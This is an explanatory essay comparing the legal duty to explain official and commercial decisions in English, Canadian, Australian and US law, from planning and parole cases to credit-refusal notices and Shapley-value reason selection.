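A government statement in Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, described the resulting duty as disclosing the judges' advice and giving reasons for departing from it. Lord Mustill had taken a broader view. He thought the prisoner should know how the minister reached the decision even if the minister agreed with the judges. In 2002 the House of Lords held that a minister could not fix these terms at all, so this particular problem no longer arose (LCCSA, *Practice and Procedure*, 2002).

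Five weeks after *Doody*, the High Court decided the Institute of Dental Surgery's challenge to its research rating. Mr Justice Sedley said that fairness requires reasons when a decision affects an interest that the law regards very highly, such as personal liberty, or when the decision looks "aberrant", meaning that something about it seems to need explaining. The institute's funding was important to it but not comparable to liberty, and the court held that fairness alone does not require reasons for an informed exercise of academic judgment.

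The college also argued that its rating was surprisingly low. To judge that, the court needed some idea of what a normal rating would have been. The Court of Appeal had such a comparison in *Cunningham* (1991), decided before *Doody*. There it required reasons from a civil service board that had given an unfairly dismissed prison officer less than half of what an industrial tribunal would probably have awarded. The judges in the college's case lacked the expertise to make a similar comparison for research in clinical dentistry, so the college lost. This is awkward, because the more a decision depends on expertise that judges lack, the harder it is to persuade them that it needs explaining.

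The funding council's weaker argument for not giving reasons was that nobody could break down the panel's collective view into them. Times Higher Education's *Judgement day for dentistry experts* reports that the court criticised this argument.

### Oakley and the football stadium

Planning disputes raised a different problem, because most people who object to a new building do not risk losing their liberty or a benefit. A council that refuses planning permission must state its reasons in full, and the applicant can appeal. If the council grants permission, neighbours cannot appeal and can only ask a court to review whether it acted lawfully. From 2003 councils also had to summarise their reasons for granting permission, but the government abolished that duty in 2013. It said that planning officers' reports to councillors usually explain the decision better than a summary would.

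That justification fails when councillors reject the report. Cambridge City Football Club wanted to build a 3,000-seat stadium on the edge of the village of Sawston, in Green Belt countryside that planning policy protects from most building. The planning officer's report recommended refusal because the benefits to the community did not amount to the "very special circumstances" that policy required. Councillors approved the stadium anyway. They gave no reasons and referred only to the report, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Thinking about reasons again* (2017).

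Karen Oakley, a local resident, lost in the High Court. Mr Justice Jay held that disagreeing with advice was not evidence that a decision was aberrant, and thought it would be odd for judges to create a general duty so soon after the government had abolished one (Simm and Roberts, 2016, *"Just because." The High Court rejects a common law duty to give reasons*). The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2017 and quashed the permission (Local Government Lawyer, *Appeal judges quash football stadium permission over failure to give reasons*).

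The judges agreed on the result but not entirely on what had triggered the duty. In extracts published by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, Lord Justice Elias relied on the residents' lasting interest in their surroundings and on the stadium's breach of Green Belt policy and the council's development plan. The councillors had also rejected a careful recommendation from an experienced officer. This strengthened the case for requiring reasons, partly because it obscured their reasoning and partly because such a disagreement itself needed explaining.

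Lord Justice Sales thought that either breach of policy would have been enough to require reasons. For him, the disagreement with the officer mattered only because it meant the council couldn't rely on the officer's report to discharge that duty. His account explains why councillors who follow their officer's advice usually don't need to give their own reasons, because readers can assume that they adopted the reasoning in the report. It explains less well why the officer's advice should matter to residents, who may reasonably want to know why councillors thought the expert was wrong.

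The two judges also disagreed about how much harm a council does by not giving reasons. Sales pointed out that an objector can sue and wait for the council to explain itself. If it doesn't, the court may infer that it had no good reasons. Elias replied that someone who only suspects a mistake may have too little evidence to get the court's permission to bring the case. Even if the case goes ahead, the council may reveal only enough to answer the particular complaint. Elias's argument is stronger, because it is expensive to start a lawsuit just to find out whether there are grounds for one.

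### Dover and the public interest

In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court approved the result in *Oakley*. A developer had applied to build 521 homes and a 90-flat retirement village in a valley in the Kent Downs, a protected Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty, and offered £5 million for local heritage sites. In a report of about 135 pages, council officers recommended approval with only 365 homes, to spare the most exposed land. The council's economic advisers said the smaller scheme would still make money, but the developer's consultants said it would turn a land value of £5.85 million into a loss of £3.03 million.

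Councillors approved all 521 homes. The minutes recorded three councillors' view that a smaller scheme "could jeopardise" the project and that screening would minimise the harm to the landscape. They contained no explanation of why the councillors preferred the developer's figures to those of their own advisers, and no response to the officers' opinion that screening would be largely ineffective.

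In *Dover*, unlike in *Oakley*, the project was large enough to need an environmental assessment. Regulations based on an EU directive therefore required the council to publish its "main reasons and considerations", and it admitted that it had not done so. The council argued that a court should merely declare the breach and let it supply the reasons later. The Supreme Court refused and quashed the permission, because the unexplained points were so central that there was substantial doubt whether the committee had understood the issues.

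That was enough to decide the case, but Lord Carnwath, with the agreement of the other four judges, also considered the common law. He said that reasons are typically necessary when councillors, against their officers' advice and despite substantial public opposition, grant permission for a project that departs in a major way from the development plan or another important policy. Such decisions need a public explanation because of their immediate impact and because they may affect how the council applies the policy in future. The second justification is close to Schauer's point that a reason given in one case guides others.

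In *Doody* the duty was owed to a man whose freedom was at stake. Bell observes in *Dover DC v CPRE Kent* (2018) that CPRE Kent, a countryside charity, complained that the council had been unfair to the public, not to the charity itself. Lord Carnwath connected the two kinds of case through open justice, the principle that people should be able to see justice being done. Courts had developed the principle for their own proceedings and later applied it to public inquiries, and he extended it to a council's planning committee. Bell thinks judges have yet to explain how far the principle extends.

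Daly (2017), in *Case Comment*, finds a similar difficulty in the argument that courts need reasons to supervise officials. Courts can now review almost every administrative decision, so the argument seems to require reasons for almost all of them. Lord Carnwath's list of circumstances limits the duty, but the needs of judges do not explain every item on it. For example, permission for a housing estate is equally hard to review whether 20 people or 2,000 objected. The number of objectors matters if the purpose of giving reasons is to respect people who took part in the process, or to keep the public's confidence.

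English courts have kept to this approach. In *R (on the application of Walsh) v Horsham District Council*, reported by Estates Gazette, councillors had overruled officers who wanted to protect a veteran tree. The court dismissed the claim and repeated that there is no general duty to explain a grant of permission, though openness and fairness may require reasons. In *Stop Portland Waste Incinerator* (2025), a case about a minister's decision on a planning appeal, Lord Justice Holgate confirmed that reasons need only address the main points in dispute.

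### Canada and Australia

Canadian judges recognised a duty to give reasons in *Baker v Canada* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had worked in Canada for 11 years without permission to stay and had four children there. When the government ordered her deportation, she asked to remain on humanitarian grounds, and an official refused by letter without saying why. Her lawyer then obtained the notes of the junior officer who had assessed her case. The officer had called the case a catastrophe and dwelt on her mental illness and the number of her children.

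In Baker v Canada, the Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness requires a written explanation in some circumstances, including when a decision is very important to the person or when a statute provides an appeal. The court accepted the immigration officer's notes as the explanation, which made the duty easy to satisfy. But Baker won her case because of those notes, which suggested bias and showed that the officer had paid too little attention to the children's interests. Without them, she would have had only a letter and little basis for challenging the decision.

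Twenty years later, in *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), the Court made the reasons the main object of review. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies posing as Canadians. The official in charge of citizenship decided that he had never been a citizen, because the law excludes children of a foreign government's representatives or employees. The Court found this decision unreasonable because the official had not dealt with strong signs in the statute and earlier cases that the exclusion covered only people with diplomatic privileges.

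Under *Vavilov*, a judge begins with the official's reasons and asks whether they justify the result. The judge may read them in light of the file, but may not replace a bad reason with a better one. If a decision could severely harm someone, the reasons must reflect that. The Court applied this approach in *Pepa v Canada* (2025). It found that a tribunal had been unreasonable in deciding that an expired visa left a woman with no right to appeal her removal. The tribunal had relied on earlier cases without properly analysing the statute or considering how harsh the consequences would be for her.

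*Vavilov* did not create a general duty to give reasons. If an official is not required to give reasons and gives none, the judge looks at the file and, if the file does not explain the decision, mainly at the outcome. In Canadian law, high stakes make it more likely that an official must give reasons, and they raise the standard that those reasons must meet.

Australia's High Court refused to recognise a general common-law duty to give reasons. In *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986), a civil servant who had been denied a promotion appealed to the board, which rejected his appeal without explanation. A lower court held that he was entitled to reasons. The High Court unanimously disagreed, though it accepted that special circumstances might require them. Chief Justice Gibbs said that the rules of fairness govern how an official makes a decision, and he found it hard to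 see how anything done afterwards could make that process unfair. He also thought that so large a change should be left to legislatures.

His argument about timing assumes that officials reason the same way whether or not they expect to explain themselves. Lord Carnwath rejected a similar distinction in *Dover*, where the council had relied on an earlier ruling that publishing reasons was a matter of informing the public after the event. He found this artificial because reasons were an essential part of the procedure.

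The Australian Parliament had already required federal officials to give reasons on request. Under section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, someone entitled to challenge a decision under the Act can ask for a written statement of the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons. The official normally has 28 days to provide it. The Act exempts some decisions, including those about criminal prosecutions. Osmond could not use the Act because he worked for a state. An Australian dealing with a federal agency may have a clearer right to reasons than an English person dealing with a council, even though Australian common law requires reasons less often.

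### Would a general duty change much?

Legal scholars have long urged English judges to adopt a general duty to give reasons. English law currently requires reasons only in exceptional cases, but Mark Elliott, writing about *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* on Public Law for Everyone, argues that the courts have made the exceptions very easy to satisfy. He thinks they should instead require public bodies to give reasons unless they can justify not doing so. In his view, objections such as national security or an excessive workload would support exempting particular decisions, but not a rule that reasons are normally unnecessary. In *Oakley*, Lord Justice Elias was "strongly attracted" to a version of this duty, under which planning authorities would have to explain any decision whose reasoning was not already clear. He decided the case on narrower grounds because he thought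 judges should develop the law one case at a time.

Sales was more cautious. He feared that a duty to agree on reasons for every permission would delay decisions and discourage people from serving as councillors, since councillors are ordinary people and many are effectively volunteers. Elias answered that councillors have officers and lawyers to help them, and can simply say which parts of the officer's report they reject.

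In *Reason-Giving in Administrative Law*, Bell (2019) examined 119 English legal challenges over officials' reasons from 2014 to 2018. She found that complete failures to give reasons were rare, and most claimants complained that the reasons they had received were inadequate. Statutes often required reasons, and officials increasingly worked from published policies, which helped to reveal their thinking. The results depended mostly on the legislation and policy behind each decision, and general ideas of fairness played a limited part.

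Bell offers four explanations for the courts' refusal to adopt a general duty. Judges doubt that such a duty would add much to the existing law. A single standard for the reasons that every public body should give is difficult to formulate. The argument that a general duty would encourage officials to behave better is weaker than its supporters suppose. And judges care less than academics about whether administrative law consists of general principles.

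*Dover* illustrates the first explanation. The council had published a long report and full minutes, so the judges had to decide whether these explained enough. Bell points out that a general duty to give adequate reasons would not have helped them. The EU's experience partly supports this, since courts there still hear many disputes about adequacy despite a general duty. But it also weakens her second explanation, because EU judges have managed with one flexible standard for decades.

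Bell's figures don't measure how often English officials give no reasons, because she counted only challenges that courts heard. If Elias is right, people who receive no explanation are less likely to get to court. A general duty would help them most, since they could complain about the lack of reasons without first proving that the decision was aberrant or affected something as important as liberty. The dental college would probably have received an explanation under such a duty, though perhaps only a short one.

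## When does losing a job, a benefit or liberty entitle a person to reasons?

In the United States, people who lose a government job or benefit usually have a constitutional right to an explanation only if the law limited the grounds on which officials could take it away. The same is true of many decisions about prisoners. The right comes from the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which forbid the federal and state governments from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The right covers state prisons, schools and welfare offices, which the Administrative Procedure Act does not.

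Courts applying the due process clauses first ask whether the person has a liberty or property interest that the Constitution protects. A person without one has no due process claim, however serious the loss. If the interest is protected, the court then decides what procedure officials must follow when they take it away.

Property in this sense includes an entitlement, meaning a job or benefit that officials may legally take away only on stated grounds. A civil servant whom the state may dismiss only for misconduct has an entitlement to the job, unlike an employee whom it may dismiss at any time for any reason. Liberty includes freedom from imprisonment, which the Constitution protects directly, and some chances of early release that state law promises to prisoners who meet its conditions.

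### Ending welfare and disability payments

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had stopped residents' welfare payments, or was about to. A recipient could object in writing beforehand, but could appear before an official only after the payments ended. The US Supreme Court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping payments, because cutting off aid during a dispute could leave an eligible person with nothing to live on.

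The ruling required two explanations. Before the hearing, the city had to say why it proposed to end the payments, so that the recipient could prepare an answer. After the hearing, the official had to give reasons for the decision and identify the evidence relied on. The Court derived the second requirement from the rule that officials must decide only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, because a statement of reasons would show that they had done so.

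For the second step, courts now use the test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972, the state agency that monitored his health sent him a questionnaire, and he replied that his condition had not improved. After obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote that it had provisionally decided he was no longer disabled, gave its reasons, and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge disputed part of the medical account, but the agency confirmed its decision and his payments ended that summer. He could have had a full hearing later, but he argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

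The government accepted that the benefit was an entitlement, so the dispute was only about procedure. The Supreme Court weighed three factors: the importance of the private interest; the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would probably reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Eldridge's interest was substantial, since a claimant could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing. But the Court considered it weaker than the interest in *Goldberg*, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty and a claimant who lost them might still qualify for welfare. On the risk of error, it thought doctors' written reports were fairly reliable, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether officials believed a witness. The agency also gave recipients its reasons, a summary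 of the evidence and access to their files before it stopped paying. The Court concluded that earlier hearings would prevent few mistakes, and that holding them for everyone and continuing payments in the meantime would be expensive. By six votes to two, it held that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his payments stopped. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that after the payments stopped, the family's lender had foreclosed on their home and creditors had repossessed their furniture.

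Under this test, reasons are easier to justify than hearings, because a letter explaining a decision costs little. The Court relied partly on the letter to Eldridge in deciding that he could do without a hearing. But under the test, procedures matter mainly because they make decisions more accurate, which Mashaw criticised in 1976. He later took the view that explaining a decision shows respect for the person. On that view, Eldridge would have had a claim to reasons even if they could not have changed the result.

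### Charges before a decision and reasons after it

The Supreme Court has sometimes required both notice of the charges and a later statement of reasons, and sometimes only one of them.

Nebraska's prisons could take away "good time", the credits that shorten a sentence, only for serious misconduct. In *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a prisoner facing this penalty must receive written notice of the charges at least 24 hours before the hearing, and afterwards a written statement of the evidence and the reasons. The prisoner would need an accurate record because other officials might later rely on the finding, for example when considering parole. The Court also thought that prison staff would act more fairly if they knew that outsiders might read their reasons. Staff could leave out facts that would put someone in danger, as long as they disclosed the omission. The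 Court required reasons even though it did not give prisoners a right to other protections common at trial, such as cross-examining witnesses or having a lawyer.

The Court later made the first step harder for prisoners. In *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), it held that 30 days in disciplinary segregation had not deprived a Hawaii prisoner of liberty, because this was not an unusual and significant hardship by the standards of prison life. For such punishments, whether a prisoner has any right to procedure depends partly on the size of the loss.

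In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Court held that a public employee who can be dismissed only for cause must first receive notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence and a chance to respond. This process can be brief if the employee can have a fuller hearing later. The Court did not add a separate requirement to give written reasons for the final decision. James Loudermill was a school security guard who, under Ohio law, could be dismissed only for cause. He had stated on his job application that he had no felony convictions. The school board discovered that he had one, for grand larceny, and dismissed him by letter for dishonesty. Loudermill said he had believed it was a misdemeanour. The letter gave the board's reason, but he had no chance to answer it before losing his job.

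The school board argued that the statute protecting Loudermill's job also set the dismissal procedure, which did not include a prior hearing, and that he had to accept both parts. The Court disagreed. A state can choose whether to limit the grounds for dismissing its employees, but once it does, the Constitution determines the minimum procedure.

Parole applicants face no charges, so the explanation afterwards matters more to them. Under Nebraska law, the parole board "shall" release an eligible prisoner unless it finds one of four grounds for waiting, such as a substantial risk that the prisoner will break the conditions of parole. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the Supreme Court said that the Constitution gives nobody a right to parole, but that this wording created an expectation of release that due process protects. The board had to hear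 the prisoner and, if it refused parole, say how he fell short. It did not have to identify the evidence, because the Court thought that would turn a prediction about someone's future conduct into a contest between opponents. A parole board can therefore satisfy *Greenholtz* by naming the standard that the prisoner failed to meet, with few of the facts that a reason would normally include.

Due process also does not require the evidence to support the board's reasons. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), two California prisoners argued that the evidence did not support the state's view that they were still dangerous. They had been allowed to speak at their hearings, see their records and learn why they were denied parole. The Supreme Court held that the federal Constitution required nothing more, and left any review of the evidence to California's courts.

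### A teacher without tenure

David Roth had a one-year contract to teach political science at a state university in Oshkosh, Wisconsin. In early 1969 the university told him it would not renew the contract, and gave no reason. Teachers there could get tenure after four years, and until then the university's rules expressly allowed it to let them go without explanation. Roth believed the university was punishing him for criticising its administrators.

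In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that due process did not entitle Roth to reasons or a hearing when the university decided not to renew his contract. To have a property interest in another year's work, he needed a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. His contract protected him only until the end of June, and nothing in it, or in any statute or rule, limited the grounds for non-renewal. He had not lost liberty either, since he was free to look for other work and the university had not accused him of anything disgraceful.

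On the same day, the Court decided *Perry v. Sindermann*, about Robert Sindermann, who had taught in the Texas state college system for ten years. His college had no formal tenure, but its faculty guide told teachers to feel that they had permanent tenure as long as their work was satisfactory. The Court let him try to prove that this assurance amounted to an entitlement. If he succeeded, the college would have to tell him the grounds for dropping him and let him argue that they were insufficient.

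A person is not entitled to reasons for a refusal just because the decision-maker usually grants such requests. In *Connecticut Board of Pardons v. Dumschat* (1981), a prisoner serving a life sentence for murder wanted to know why the board had refused to shorten it. The board granted about three-quarters of requests like his, but the statute set no criteria for the board's decisions, so the Supreme Court held that the board did not owe him reasons.

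These cases treat reasons as a way to check whether officials have kept to a limit on their power. If a university may let a teacher go for any reason, then any reason it gives is sufficient. But every public body has some limits. The university could not lawfully have dropped Roth because of his race or for protected speech, and its silence made such a motive harder to prove. The Court answered that he could pursue his free speech claim separately, which he was already doing.

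In his *Roth* dissent, Justice Marshall argued that Roth was entitled to an explanation and a chance to respond, and remarked that giving reasons is not burdensome when they exist. His argument is strongest for the explanation, because the university could have written a short letter with little effort. The majority's rule also gives employers a motive to stay silent, because Roth could have demanded a hearing to clear his name if the university had publicly accused him of dishonesty when it let him go.

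### Removing a Federal Reserve governor

Each of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serves a 14-year term "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". In August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency publicly accused Lisa Cook, one of the governors, of mortgage fraud. Within half an hour, President Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he sent her a letter purporting to dismiss her. He wrote that she had signed two mortgage agreements two weeks apart, each stating that a different property would be her primary residence, and that this was "deceitful and potentially criminal" or at least grossly negligent. Cook has denied the allegations, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

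Like Loudermill, Cook had received the reasons for her dismissal without first having a chance to answer them. A trial judge ordered the Federal Reserve to let her stay in office during her lawsuit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The Court refused by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts based the decision on the Federal Reserve Act, so he did not need to decide whether Cook's office was her property, which had been the basis of the trial judge's ruling on due process.

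The Act does not mention notice or a hearing. But in *Reagan v. United States* (1901), the Court had said that "notice and hearing are essential" before an officer who serves for a fixed period can be removed. Roberts reasoned that Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 against this background.

Before making a final decision, the President had to give Cook at least some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The whole exchange could take place in writing, without a meeting or a trial. His social media post was inadequate because it did not clearly explain the charge or invite a reply. The Supreme Court allowed him to try again with the proper procedure.

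The opinion does not separately require the president to give reasons after hearing from Cook. In practice he would probably need to, because the Court also held that judges can review whether his cause is sufficient. It did not fully define "cause", but set a substantial threshold that depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. Judges may ask whether the alleged misconduct shows that the governor is unfit for office or is merely an excuse to appoint someone more to the president's liking. Roberts repeated his statement in the census case that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens.

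In this interim ruling, the Court decided that the government was unlikely to win its appeal, not that Cook must keep her job. Justice Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, stressed that no court had yet established the facts. The mortgage documents were not in the record.

Justice Thomas argued in dissent that nobody owns a public office, so due process did not protect Cook's. He also would not read a right to notice into a statute that did not mention one. A month before Congress restored the words "for cause" to the Federal Reserve Act in 1935, it had allowed the President to remove members of the National Labor Relations Board only "upon notice and hearing". Thomas dismissed the sentence in *Reagan* as an aside in a case that the officer had lost. He added that hundreds of statutes set fixed terms for officers, and nobody thinks all of those officers are entitled to hearings.

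Roberts answered that a term is not really fixed if the President can end it at will, and that Congress sometimes spells out what the law already requires. The contrast with the labour board gives Thomas's argument some force. But the government had conceded that a statute listing specific causes for removal would require notice and a hearing. *Reagan* states that rule in the same sentence as the rule for fixed terms, so it is hard to accept one and reject the other.

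Thomas also thought that the alleged fraud was sufficient cause to remove Cook, that the Constitution lets the President remove Federal Reserve governors at will, and that courts could not order the Fed to keep her in office. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, would have ruled quickly, in autumn 2025, and addressed only the trial judge's two grounds. He thought both were wrong because misconduct before taking office can be a cause for removal and Cook had no property interest in her seat.

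Justice Barrett agreed that the Court had decided too much too soon. She also pointed out that the trial judge's order barred Cook's removal on "the grounds stated" in the President's letter, which seemed to rule out dismissing her over the mortgages even after a full trial. Her reading is closer to the order's wording, but the majority read the order as blocking only the existing letter, which leaves the President free to make the same charge again.

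### Removing a trade commissioner

The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and its statute allowed the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, telling her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He alleged none of the statute's grounds.

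In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on the same day as Cook's case, six justices upheld the President's power to remove Slaughter without cause. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to remove at will the officials who exercise it for him. The statutory limit on removal was therefore invalid. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same limit for the same commission. Since the President no longer needed a cause to remove Slaughter, there was no charge for her to answer.

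Roberts relied on accountability to voters, which does not require reasons. If the President controls the commissioners, voters know whom to blame when the commissioners use their power badly. Mashaw started from a similar worry about unelected officials, but concluded that they should have to explain their decisions to the people affected. Under *Slaughter*, the public knows that the President is responsible for a commissioner's removal, but the commissioner has no right to learn the reason.

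The same President tried to remove both women from the boards of federal agencies before their terms ended. The trade commission's statute listed the grounds for removal more precisely than the Federal Reserve Act does, so under the rule in *Reagan* Slaughter would have had at least as good a claim to notice as Cook if her statute had been valid. The decisive difference was that a valid law still limited the President's grounds for removing Cook. A trade commissioner now has less security during a seven-year term than Roth had during his one-year contract, since the university could not have dismissed him mid-year without due process.

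The Supreme Court let the limit on removing Federal Reserve governors stand because of what the institution does. It compared the Federal Reserve to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept largely free of presidential control, and said that even a suspicion of political interference could undermine monetary policy. Cook's right to notice therefore rests more on the public's interest in an independent central bank than on anything she personally stood to lose. Thomas and Barrett both doubted that the two decisions were consistent, because the Federal Reserve also regulates private banks, which looks like the executive power that *Slaughter* reserves to the President. If a later Court agreed and struck down the limit, governors would also lose the right to notice.

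## When must a lender or other company explain a refusal?

American companies can usually refuse to deal with someone without saying why. The due process clauses restrict governments, so they don't help someone a gym or wholesaler turns away. Civil rights laws forbid many companies to refuse people on grounds such as race, but such a ban doesn't by itself require a company to give its reason.

Two federal statutes make exceptions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers anyone who decides against a person because of a consumer report, such as a credit history or a tenant screening file, but it mostly requires the decision-maker to say where the information came from. Lenders often have to comply with both.

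### Why Congress made lenders explain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status but did not require them to give reasons. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to other grounds, including race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and added a duty to give reasons. The Act now entitles every applicant who suffers "adverse action" to a statement of the lender's specific reasons.

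Congress wanted this duty to deter discrimination. It reasoned that lenders would hesitate to discriminate "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions" (quoted in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

Congress also wanted applicants to learn from the reasons they were given. The 1976 legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives three examples: a short time living in the area, a recent change of job, and too much existing debt. Reasons like these are more useful to applicants than being told only that they failed to meet the lender's standards, and they let applicants correct a lender's mistake.

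Loan applicants aren't entitled to a loan in the sense that mattered in *Roth*, the case of the teacher without tenure, because lenders can set their own standards and the Act prohibits only a few grounds for refusal. Congress nevertheless required lenders by statute to give applicants roughly the explanation that Justice Marshall thought Roth was owed under the Constitution.

### Which refusals count

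The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, implements the Act through Regulation B. Under that regulation, a lender takes adverse action if it refuses to lend substantially the amount requested, or to do so on substantially the terms requested, unless it makes a counteroffer that the applicant accepts. It also does so if it refuses a request for a higher credit limit, or if it closes an account or worsens the account's terms without doing the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class.

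Because of this last condition, a bank that raises the interest rate on every card of one type doesn't have to explain the increase to each customer. But a bank that closes only the cards with limits under $400 must notify everyone who loses one.

A lender that acts on an account because the customer is currently in default doesn't have to give reasons, though it usually does if the default is in the past. A card issuer also doesn't have to give reasons if it declines a purchase in a shop because the customer is over the limit or the spending pattern suggests fraud. This means issuers don't have to reveal how their fraud checks work each time they block a payment.

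Someone can be an applicant without filling in a form. If someone phones to ask about mortgages and an employee describes the lender's general policies, the caller has only made an inquiry. If the employee considers the caller's own finances and says the lender would turn them down, the call counts as an application and the lender must send a notice. The difference depends on how the lender responds, not on what the caller asked for. A lender can therefore avoid the duty by declining to assess anyone over the phone, but not by assessing them informally.

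The duty falls on those who take part in the credit decision. A car dealer who only passes applications on to lenders must not discriminate, but need not give reasons for a refusal. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, if the dealer sends an application to several lenders and the buyer accepts credit from one of them, the others need not explain their refusals. If the buyer accepts no offer, every lender that refused must send a notice, directly or through the dealer. If one notice gives reasons for several lenders, it must show which reasons each lender relied on.

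A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A notice of adverse action must either give the reasons or say that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to provide them. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give the decision and the reasons orally.

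Larger businesses have a weaker right to reasons. When a company's revenue was above $1 million in the previous year, the lender has to give written reasons only if the company asks in writing, and the lender doesn't have to tell the company that it can ask. A manufacturer refused a $20 million loan may therefore be told less than a student refused a credit card, though the manufacturer can probably hire someone who knows to ask.

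### What the notice must contain

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough for a lender to say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If an employee assessed the application, the reasons must come from the parts of the applicant's record that the employee reviewed. If the lender used a scoring system, they must come from the factors in the score. A lender that uses both methods must take its reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. A lender that had enough information to decide can't give a missing document as the reason.

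Even so, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had not lived there long enough. If the age of the applicant's car was an actual reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to say whether the car was too old or too new.

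The CFPB publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, such as an incomplete application or too few credit references. If none of them is accurate, the lender must write in the actual reason instead of ticking the nearest one. For example, a lender that accepts references only from banks should write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the broader entry about credit references.

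### Decisions that rely on a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers many more kinds of company. Its notice duty applies to "any person" who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report. That includes employers, landlords and insurers, as the CFPB pointed out in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). They must tell the person affected about the decision and name the agency that supplied the report. They must also say that the person can request a free copy within 60 days and dispute any mistakes in it.

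None of this requires a landlord to say which part of the report was decisive. A landlord who used a credit score must disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if one was the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit). These factors explain the score, but not necessarily the landlord's decision. The notice must also state that the reporting agency didn't make the decision and can't explain it.

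Congress required notice where a company relies on a file that the person did not write and may never have seen, and the main remedy is access to that file. If a landlord rejects a tenant after reading a screening report that lists an eviction, the landlord must send a notice, and the tenant can then get the report and find out that the eviction was someone else's. A landlord who rejects the same tenant after taking a dislike to him at a viewing owes him nothing under this Act, although the tenant loses the home in both cases.

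A lender who refuses credit because of a report has to satisfy both statutes. If it refused a loan because the report showed overdue debts, for example, it must give that reason. It can't just say that it consulted a credit report, or list the factors that lowered the applicant's score.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires notice to some people whose applications succeed. If a lender relies on a consumer report to offer someone materially worse terms than the best ones available to many of its customers, it generally has to tell that person. Otherwise, a borrower might pay a higher interest rate for years because of an unsuspected mistake in their file.

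### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives points for facts such as the length of a person's credit history, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is too low. A refused applicant has usually lost points on several factors, so the lender needs a way to pick the principal ones. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants.

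The two methods can give different answers. Suppose that the pass mark is 140 and an applicant scores 90:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Payment record | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 140 | 165 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's largest shortfall is 25 points for using too much of their credit limit. Compared with all applicants, it is 35 points for a short credit history. The first comparison is more useful to someone who wants to qualify because it measures how far they are from approval, while the second partly measures how far they are from people who qualified easily. The regulator accepts either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results.

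### Shapley values and joint effects

Some lenders now use machine-learning models, in which the effect of one factor can depend on another and each factor may not have its own points. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using the Shapley value to choose reasons from such models. The Shapley value is a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

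The method starts with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It replaces the reference applicant's details with the real applicant's, one factor at a time, and records how much each replacement raises the predicted risk. Because a replacement's effect can depend on which factors have already been replaced, the method averages each factor's effect over every possible order. These averages add up to the difference in risk score between the two applicants, and the lender names the factors with the largest averages. On a simple scorecard, where factors don't interact, each factor's average is the applicant's shortfall from the reference on that factor, much as in the official methods.

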